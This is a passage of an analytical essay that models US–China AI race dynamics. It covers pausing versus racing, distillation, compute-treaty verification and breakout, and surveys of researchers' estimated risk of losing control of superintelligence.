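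Tan's formula for safety can be used to estimate how much those months could reduce the risk. The chance of an aligned system is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how quickly the research produces results. Suppose two years of research would leave a 30% risk of doom. Seven more months would reduce the risk to about 21%. With W and L at 1 and D at 9, a mutual race at 30% and letting the rival win at 21% both have an expected value of about −2.7. A seven-month delay would therefore be just long enough to make pausing as good as racing.

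This estimate is generous because it counts every month of the leader's pause as a month of useful safety research and assumes that the rival adopts whatever the researchers find. If only half the time were useful, the delay would have to last 14 months. The paused country's researchers might also learn less, since they would be studying older models than the rival was building.

The length of the delay depends on how much the follower copies the leader. Suppose the leader pauses when it is two years from superintelligence and the follower is seven months behind. A follower that relies entirely on its own work will finish in 31 months, so the pause delays superintelligence by seven months. If half the follower's speed comes from copying the leader, it will catch up in seven months, then move at half speed because it has nothing left to copy. It will finish in 55 months, a delay of 31 months.

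A self-reliant follower would also take the lead. If the leader paused for a year and then resumed, it would be five months behind and would have given up a strong position for a seven-month delay. If the follower slowed to half speed once it caught up, it would be only two and a half months ahead.

### How much followers depend on the leader

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, data and talent, from those it derives from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

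Chinese AI models are currently about half a year behind American ones. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), an online forum thread, gives a recent example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, scored 162. An American model had first passed that score exactly six months earlier.

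The America First Policy Institute argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the steadiness of the gap is evidence of copying. It notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and says a cycle of distilling an American model and then releasing a Chinese one explains this better than independent innovation does. Without distillation, it says, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

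A steady gap could have other causes. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others know what to aim for, even if they never use its model. The gap also looks much less steady when measured in index points than in months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank that wants to protect the American lead, shows the gap shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then widening to nine by that November. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

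The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the evidence that Chinese companies couldn't do without it. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's allegations about its competitors. When Anthropic released a new model, the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. If that is right, MiniMax wanted the newest model rather than just any American model, and a pause would have deprived it of the next one.

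A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found companies and researchers using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. But Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. It can supply training data and let a developer shorten or skip some stages, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Chinese researchers also make innovations of their own. Toner adds that nobody can tell from public information how much distillation contributes.

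If American laboratories stopped training new models, China would lose access to new American advances, but its developers could still smuggle chips and rent foreign hardware. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes these as two of the ways they try to overcome a large and growing shortage of computing power caused by export controls. Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as using smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one to two years behind instead of four or five.

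*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A widening gap would show that China depends on American technology, but because both restrictions are tightening at once, it wouldn't show how much of that dependence is on American models.

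mtslive's blog essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation. It proposes measuring how much of a typical Chinese release derives from the public abilities of American models, which nobody has done.

One point in the essay weakens the case for a pause. Followers distil released models, so a laboratory could deprive them of new ones by keeping its best systems private while continuing to improve them. A country that races in secret would therefore get much the same benefit as one that stops. The main difference is that a secret project still produces model files and ideas that a spy could steal.

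On this evidence, a leading country that stopped today could count on a delay of roughly six months. It might get much more, but that depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Unlike the rivals considered so far, which were certain to race, China probably won't race in the example from *The Manhattan Trap*. The United States considers losing control of superintelligence and China building it equally bad. It builds because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% chance that China builds instead.

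That choice reversed once doom was more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The table shows how this ratio changes with the chance that China builds, still assuming that a Chinese system would also carry a 10% risk. It also includes the case of a government that wants to win as much as it fears losing.

| Chance that China builds if the United States doesn't | How many times worse than domination doom must be, if the United States only fears losing | The same, if it values winning equally |
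|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 11 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 |

As the chance that the rival races approaches certainty, no ratio is high enough to justify restraint, which matches the two-country model's result for a rival that is racing. The example's conditions for restraint are fairly mild because it assumes that China is 80% likely to stay out of the race.

A government could also change its mind and hold back even if it thought doom was no worse than domination. It would do so if it thought China was less than 10% likely to build, or that its own risk of losing control was above 20%. It might do the same once it counted the risks of war and a coup that Katzke and Futerman describe. If those two risks and the risk of losing control were each 10%, the combined chance of failure would be 27%. A government that considers all these failures equally bad would find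 that worse than the 20% risk of holding back.

Provoking China would not necessarily reverse the decision. Suppose an American project made China certain to build a second superintelligence, with a 10% chance of being unaligned and an r of 1. The total risk of doom would rise from 10% to 19%, just below the 20% threshold. An additional chance of war above about one percentage point would then reverse the decision.

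The 20% is made up, and the evidence about China's intentions is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, because its officials don't talk or act in public as if it were, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The paper warns that China might start racing if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. But Roussel and colleagues cite an American think tank's observation that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

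The figure also depends on how long the pause lasts. China might have a 5% chance of building superintelligence during a one-year American pause, but an 80% chance of building it eventually if the United States never did. A government could reasonably accept a 5% risk but not an 80% one, so the example supports a short pause much more readily than a permanent one.

### A pause that can still win

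In the model from Roussel and colleagues, pausing can be the better choice even against a racing rival, because a country that "pauses" takes every precaution but stays in the contest. A racing country takes only 85% of the possible precautions, so it has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. One of the two always wins, and the payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 0 for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe.

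How much a pause lowers a country's chance of winning depends on technological uncertainty, σ. When two countries are evenly matched and only one races, the racing country's odds of winning are e^(0.15/σ) to 1. If σ is 0.1, the odds are about 4.5 to 1, and the pausing country wins 18% of the time. If σ is 0.2, luck plays a larger part, and the pausing country wins 32% of the time.

If σ is 0.1 and the rival pauses, a country that also pauses has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it has an 82% chance of winning, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth about 0.69 − 0.12C. Pausing is better when C is above about 1.6.

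If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, since catastrophe follows 15% of the time whoever wins. Pausing is worth about 0.18 − 0.123C. By pausing, the country gives up 0.24 in expected winnings to reduce its expected losses by 0.027C, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

| Two evenly matched countries | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pausing country beats a racing one | 18% | 32% |
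| Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pause if the rival races, when C is above | 8.9 | 2.2 |

The thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption, C is below the lower threshold and both countries race. In Trust, C is between the two thresholds and each country does best by copying the other, as in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, C is high enough that a mutual race is no longer stable and both countries pause. In Subversion, a leader pauses and a laggard races.

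These costs are on a different scale from D. The two-country model measures losses relative to a world without superintelligence, while Roussel and colleagues measure them relative to a safe defeat. If W and L are both 1, a D of 9 becomes a C of 4. Countries with those values would be in Trust if σ were 0.1, and would need an agreement. If σ were 0.2, they would be in Safe Harmony and would not need one, even though their preferences would be the same.

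Restraint is also easier when winning is worth less compared with losing safely. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds at σ = 0.1 fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Each threshold also rises with a country's own chance of losing, so a country that is ahead and one that is behind can respond very differently to the same danger.

| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike (σ = 0.1) | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races |
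|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C above 0.4 | C above 4.3 | C above 2.8 | C above 13.4 |
| 90% | always | C above 1.0 | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

Racing turns some of a country's losses into wins, so it helps a country that would already win nine times in ten less than it helps its rival. Suppose the leader has that 90% chance and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. This is Subversion. The leader's pause makes it easier to overtake, but still reduces the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%.

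If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the laggard would pause once the leader has, because any C high enough to make the leader pause against a racing laggard is also high enough to make the laggard follow. Subversion appears at this level of uncertainty only when the leader's chance of winning is above about 79%. A moderate lead can therefore be better for mutual restraint than a large one, because a laggard that is far behind has less to lose by gambling.

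In this model, one country still builds superintelligence even when both pause, so a pause in the model is quite different from a moratorium that a government might sign.

The thresholds rise sharply if pausing lowers the country's chance of winning further. At σ = 0.1, an evenly matched country that paused while its rival raced kept an 18% chance, and C had to reach 8.9 for pausing to be better than racing. If the country kept only a 5% chance, C would have to reach 50, and if it kept 1%, about 277. A country that actually stopped would have no chance of winning, so racing would be better however large C was, as in the two-country model with r at 0.

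Assuming that racing is more dangerous doesn't strengthen the case for pausing alone either. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 30%, the threshold for pausing against a racing rival would rise from 8.9 to about 21. This is because, in the model, a rival that takes twice the risk also gains twice the head start, which leaves a careful country with less than a 5% chance of winning. If the danger came from the difficulty of alignment and not from cutting corners, there would be no reason to expect the rival to gain this extra speed.

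In this model, as in the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, enough care removes the risk entirely, so Tegmark can't use the result without giving up one of his premises. If full precautions still left a substantial risk, a careful winner would prevent fewer catastrophes, and the case for pausing while a rival races would be weaker.

Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, recommends a policy similar to this kind of pause for the United States in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* American laboratories would run their research below full speed but keep deploying AI. Parrack thinks they could do this without falling behind because the United States has about nine times China's computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with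 equally capable models. It could therefore give up some of that speed for safety.

If Parrack is right, the United States could be much more careful without giving up much of its chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint is the better choice under that condition. The United States could lose its advantage if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Distillation or theft could also erase the advantage, and Parrack wants the laboratories to spend some of the time gained by slowing down on improving their security.

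## What a pause by agreement requires

A country that pauses alone needs either a lead large enough to give some of it up or a rival that slows down when it has nobody to copy. If both countries pause together, they need neither of these, and they don't have to care about each other. Suppose W and L are 1, D is 9, and both governments think the risk of doom is 20%. A country that raced while its rival paused would lose 1 unit on average, but it would lose nothing if it paused too, so each has a selfish reason to keep its word.

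The agreement can still fail, because a government that expects its rival to cheat will cheat first. If its rival races, a country loses 1.8 units by racing and 2.6 by pausing. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, and the amount of trust needed to escape it depends on p.

### How much trust is enough

Let q be a country's confidence that its rival will pause. If the rival does pause, the country is better off by pD − (1−p) for having paused as well. If the rival races, the country is worse off by 1−p. Pausing is worthwhile when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected cost:

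q(pD − (1−p)) ≥ (1−q)(1−p)

This simplifies to:

q ≥ (1−p)/(pD)

| Probability of misalignment (p) | Confidence needed (q) when D = 9 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

The more likely a country thinks disaster is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to pause. If it puts the probability at 10%, which is p* for these stakes, it needs to be certain that its rival won't cheat. At 50%, it should pause even if it thinks its rival is almost 89% likely to cheat.

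Fear of losing has the opposite effect. L, the harm from a rival's victory, dropped out of p*, but it matters again when a country isn't sure its rival will stop. If a rival's victory would be three times as bad as the country's own would be good (L = 3), the confidence it needs that the rival will stop rises from 44% to 62% at a 20% risk.

Belief in the danger helps only if each side knows that the other shares it. Suppose the American government puts the risk at 50% but knows that Chinese leaders put it at 5%. At 5%, racing against a paused rival is worth +0.5, so the Americans should expect China to race and have no reason to pause despite their own fear. The result is much the same if Chinese leaders also put the risk at 50% but Washington doesn't know it.

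In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon gives an example of a leader changing his mind. Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and was depressed for two weeks. Bourgon believes that this did much to bring Reagan to the negotiating table with Gorbachev. An agreement also requires the other side to know that a leader has changed his mind. A government could show that it means to stop by letting its rival inspect its data centres.

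### What inspections add

Inspections can raise q, and they also reduce the q a country needs. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability m, early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms. The cheat then has the race to itself only with probability 1−m, and the condition becomes:

q ≥ (1−m)(1−p)/(pD)

If inspectors catch three cheats in four, the confidence a country needs that its rival will pause falls from 44% to 11% at a 20% risk. At a 5% risk without inspections, no level of confidence is enough, because racing is the better choice even against a rival that is sure to pause. With the same inspectors, 53% confidence is enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification can "transform strategic deadlocks into viable compromises". In this model, it does so by turning a prisoner's dilemma into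 an assurance game.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's rules mostly concern how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
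|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed on monitored chips |

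Under these limits, nobody could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations if each performed 10^15 a second.

The draft concentrates on chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They then ask how well each task would still work if a dangerous project needed less and less computing power.

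Known chips are the easiest to deal with. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. New chips are also manageable because few companies make them or the equipment they require. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, and that governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

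Finding existing chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. It had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking for large sites and using public sources. Governments with spies, sales records and powers of inspection could presumably do better.

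Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a hidden site of that size would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over a day. In a year, it could perform about 300 times the limit. A country could therefore exceed the treaty's limit undetected by satellite, but nobody knows whether it could build a superintelligence that way.

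Inspectors also can't rule out secret data centres by visiting the ones a country shows them. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing the number of chips that factories have produced with the number inspectors can account for. If nearly all the chips are accounted for, any secret project must be small.

Banned research leaves fewer physical traces. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including some aimed at covert projects. A researcher with a good idea and a small computer would still be hard to catch.

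### What inspections give away

Governments seldom let inspectors see everything, even though that would make cheating very difficult. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an agreement has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides reach no agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

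In the model, one state could arm in secret while another watches for it. Suppose the first state values keeping the agreement at 10 units and a successful secret programme at 40, both relative to the agreement collapsing. The programme costs 0.5 units a year and has a 10% chance of success each year, so a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 3.5 units. The state loses the 10 units if its rival detects the programme before it succeeds, or if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about it.

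If spies and satellites detect 20% of unfinished programmes each year, a state that cheats has a 28% chance of losing the 10 units. Its expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 40%, the expected loss rises to 4.6 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But if those inspectors also learn where the state's defences are weak, their own government may be tempted to break the agreement and attack.

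Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because he expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

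AI looks like a hard case for arms control, because the same data centre might hold a company's trade secrets, run an intelligence agency's software and train a banned model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", because civilian and military systems are often identical and telling them apart would expose both commercial and intelligence secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable.

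A pause on superintelligence avoids part of this problem because it bans civilian and military projects alike. Inspectors need to know how large a training run is, but not what it is for, though they still have to get close to the chips to measure its size.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check computations without revealing them. Equipment on a data centre's network would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data passing through the network. The string reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later sees the data can use it to confirm that nothing has been changed. The owner would then send the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Software there would check that the data matched the commitment and that the computation had followed the rules. Only the result of these checks would leave the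 neutral data centre.

Nobody has built a large-scale system for verifying rules about data-centre computing. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments couldn't yet verify such rules, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They thought engineers might be able to design and install network equipment for this in as little as several months, while new chips with built-in checks would take years. An agreement signed before these tools are ready would have to rely on cruder methods, such as resident inspectors and switched-off machines. These could work sooner, but inspectors who can't tell permitted work from forbidden work would have to stop both.

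### Breaking out

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who considers a safety treaty fanciful because "breakout" is too easy. He argues that any government alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Both sides would then be tempted to dash for superintelligence, and each would expect the other to do the same.

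He is right that governments may learn about the prize as well as the danger. If they raised their estimates of W and L from 1 to 3 and kept D at 9, p* would rise from 10% to 25%. Two governments that thought the risk was 20% would then need good inspections to keep an agreement. The treaty becomes easier only if their estimate of the danger rises faster than their estimate of the prize.

A breakout would also be easier the closer countries are to superintelligence when they stop. A country five years away would have to hide a large project for years, while one five weeks away could finish before the inspectors' next visit. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before any system can automate AI research. After that point, inspectors would have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If Amodei is right about how much AI now contributes to building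 its successors, the time left for such a halt is already shrinking.

MIRI's draft lets countries keep their chips, which makes a breakout quicker. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped both the chips and the factories. But keeping the chips also lets a country that kept its word rejoin the race if it catches its rival cheating, as the formula with m assumes.

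Hunter Ash is more worried about undetected cheating. Retaliation would indeed come too late once a rival had secretly finished an aligned superintelligence, but not every rival needs to be deterred. A rival that puts the risk at 20% would lose 1 unit on average by building in secret, even if certain that nobody would find out. A rival that puts the risk at 5% would gain 0.5, so an agreement has to deter it while it is still building. In the model, catching cheats more than 53% of the time is enough, because a rival that expects cheating to lead to an open race does better by complying.

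Ash's claim that restraint makes sense only if the risk of doom is well above 50% also assumes that nobody can detect a secret project. Even if doom is only as bad as winning is good, inspectors who catch three in four cheats lower that threshold to 20%. The most important part of Ash's objection is that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If inspectors would catch almost no cheats, the agreement depends entirely on what each side believes about the other.

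### More countries and better algorithms

With more than two countries, each must be confident that all the others will pause. Suppose a country needs to be 44% sure that nobody else is racing. If it has one rival, that rival must be 44% likely to pause. If it has five, and they decide independently, each must be 85% likely to pause.

Few countries could race now, and the ones that could are in a strong position to stop the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would catch up with them in a couple of years. The coalition would use that time to offer other countries security and access to AI, and to threaten them with sanctions and a ban on chip sales. A country that can't buy chips or the machines for making them will find it hard to start. Cutting off supplies would do much less to stop a country that already has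 a large stock of chips.

Better algorithms could make the chips matter less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs a million H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in just over four years, and satellites might not be able to find it. The treaty's limits would also weaken, because after five years a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

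Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, although Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty could survive slow improvement if governments kept lowering its limits, but a jump might leave them no time to react.

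### Keeping an agreement year after year

In the two-country model, each government chooses only once, but real governments would have to keep choosing. RAND's researchers study this in the repeated version of their game, where the two countries choose their pace again each round and AGI has a fixed chance, g, of arriving in any round. Until it arrives, both countries collect returns from the AI they already have.

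Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called grim trigger, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that accelerates first is ahead for only one round before its rival responds. But whenever AGI arrives, the country pays the full catastrophe cost, c. If interim returns are the same at either pace, keeping to the baseline is better when:

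c > g(0.5−x)(A−B)

Without g, this is the condition for escaping the prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game. In the earlier example, (0.5−x)(A−B) was 1.6 and c was 1, so the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, the same two countries can cooperate as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 62.5%.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating within one round. If it takes longer, g has to be the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each quarter, cheating could go unnoticed for more than two years and still not be worthwhile. If the chance were 40% a quarter, six months unnoticed would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster as AGI gets closer.

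Returns earned before AGI arrives can make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. Suppose each country earns 1 unit a round when both keep to the baseline, 1.5 when it accelerates alone and 0.5 when both accelerate. If g is 10%, AGI is probably many rounds away, and a country that cheated would lose far more in later rounds than it gained in the first. Now suppose that faster progress means better products, so both would earn 1.2 units a round by accelerating together instead of 0.5. Grim trigger then fails whatever the value of g, because both countries would earn more under the punishment for cheating than by keeping to the baseline.

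The second case may be closer to the truth, given how much money AI companies make from each new model. An agreement would be easier to keep if it let them go on selling their existing models, as MIRI's draft does, or if governments could offer something else in return for the lost income.

### The threat of sabotage

Countries might enforce restraint without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks on its training runs and escalate to bombing its data centres.

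In the two-country model, force can substitute for trust. If a country is 44% sure that it could stop a rival's project, it has as much reason to pause as if it were 44% sure that the rival would pause by itself. A country can also rely on both. If it thinks its rival is 20% likely to pause, and that sabotage would work 31% of the time if the rival didn't, it is 45% sure that the rival won't finish.

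The danger of a pause by agreement is that it could lead to war. At a 20% risk of doom, a paused country expects to lose 2.6 units if its rival builds superintelligence. An attack with a 44% chance of success reduces that expected loss by about 1.2 units. If war would be half as bad as doom, the government should be willing to attack even at a one-in-four chance of starting a war.

The experts in Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about how likely such attacks are. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent would attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat a well-prepared nuclear power's deterrent. If he is right, states would have much less reason to strike. Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on what they believe, even if Fearon is right. He adds that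 a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, so the threat of retaliation may not prevent one.

The risk of sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept, because an air force could pick targets from the same register of every large data centre that inspectors would use. Mueller lists concealment among the ways a state could protect its AGI projects, but hiding chips from bombers also hides them from inspectors. Harack and colleagues hope that sealed, monitored containers could allow a state to prove what its chips are doing without revealing exactly where they are, though this needs more research.

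The threat could still push countries towards an agreement. Harack and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to having an unbeatable surprise weapon might want to give it up, if it could, to avoid provoking a desperate attack. Inspections would let such a nation prove that it had given the weapon up.

### What has to change before the pause ends

A pause gives researchers time, but it doesn't by itself make superintelligence safer. If p is 20% when the countries stop and still 20% when the agreement ends, they face the same choice as before. Their position could be worse if better algorithms have made cheating easier.

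Partial success in research could also make the pause collapse while the risk is still much higher than either government would like. Suppose research cuts the risk from 20% to 8%. That is below p*, so racing against a paused rival is now worth +0.2, and each country has a reason to break the agreement. If both do, each loses 0.72 on average.

Good inspections would let the countries wait longer. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, the agreement could hold until the risk fell to about 1%. A fixed end date would make the agreement harder to keep. Abraham and colleagues note that when two players in a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

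Scher and colleagues would tie the end of the halt to conditions instead of a date. These might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and a single project under global monitoring to build the next systems. A joint project would address the incentive to race when the halt ends, since neither country would be trying to finish first. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that the halt could last for decades.

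Throughout a pause, governments would have to watch for secret projects while knowing less and less about what such a project could achieve. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a hidden rival against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If alignment research had made little progress by then, leaders would face the same choice they had signed the agreement to avoid.

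## What researchers, laboratories and governments believe

In the two-country model, an agreement to pause is easiest to keep when both governments put the probability of misalignment, p, above their threshold, p*, and each knows that the other does. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have published an estimate of p. AI researchers have offered many estimates, but often of different things.

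### The probabilities researchers give

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. A journal published the results in 2025. Most participants answered one of three questions about extinction, and nearly all estimated how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run.

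| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

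The second question is closest to what "doom" means here. The first also covers extinction by other means, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The fourth could cover outcomes less severe than extinction, and it is the only one with an instruction to assume that someone builds the technology.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so nobody could consistently think extinction from loss of control more likely than extinction from AI in general. The median estimate for loss of control is higher because different people answered each question, and mentioning a loss of control probably made disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording.

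Researchers' answers to the same question also varied widely. On the control question, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, p* is 10%. Between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Taken at face value, these answers would put about half of the field in an assurance game and the other half in a prisoner's dilemma.

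But p is the chance of doom *if* somebody builds superintelligence, and the three extinction questions didn't include that condition. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, and a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, has a p of 20%. Answers to the first question also need adjusting downward, because some of the risk may come from misuse rather than misalignment. The survey doesn't include enough information to make either adjustment.

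Roussel and colleagues mix these categories when they justify their 15% risk from racing. They rely partly on the finding that 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters. The lower figure comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes and the higher from the questions about extinction. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a "bad or extremely bad" outcome, a much broader category, at 31%. Their 15% is a reasonable guess, but nobody in either survey estimated the risk a government would take by racing.

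The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, assuming that any change would affect every project equally. This assumption removes the fear of falling behind, yet only 35% wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Most researchers in 2023 therefore did not want a coordinated slowdown, let alone a pause, although 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

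These views are now three years old, and the same researchers were badly wrong about how fast AI would improve. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. It took less than three. An OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by early September 2026, and Smith suggests this is one reason warnings about AI suddenly attracted so much attention that month. The researchers could still be right about the danger, but many of them presumably assumed there would be decades to work on alignment.

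Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this kind of effect can be. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, people who had chosen to attend answered a question adapted from the survey. Their median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers.

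### From near zero to 99%

Individual experts disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero.

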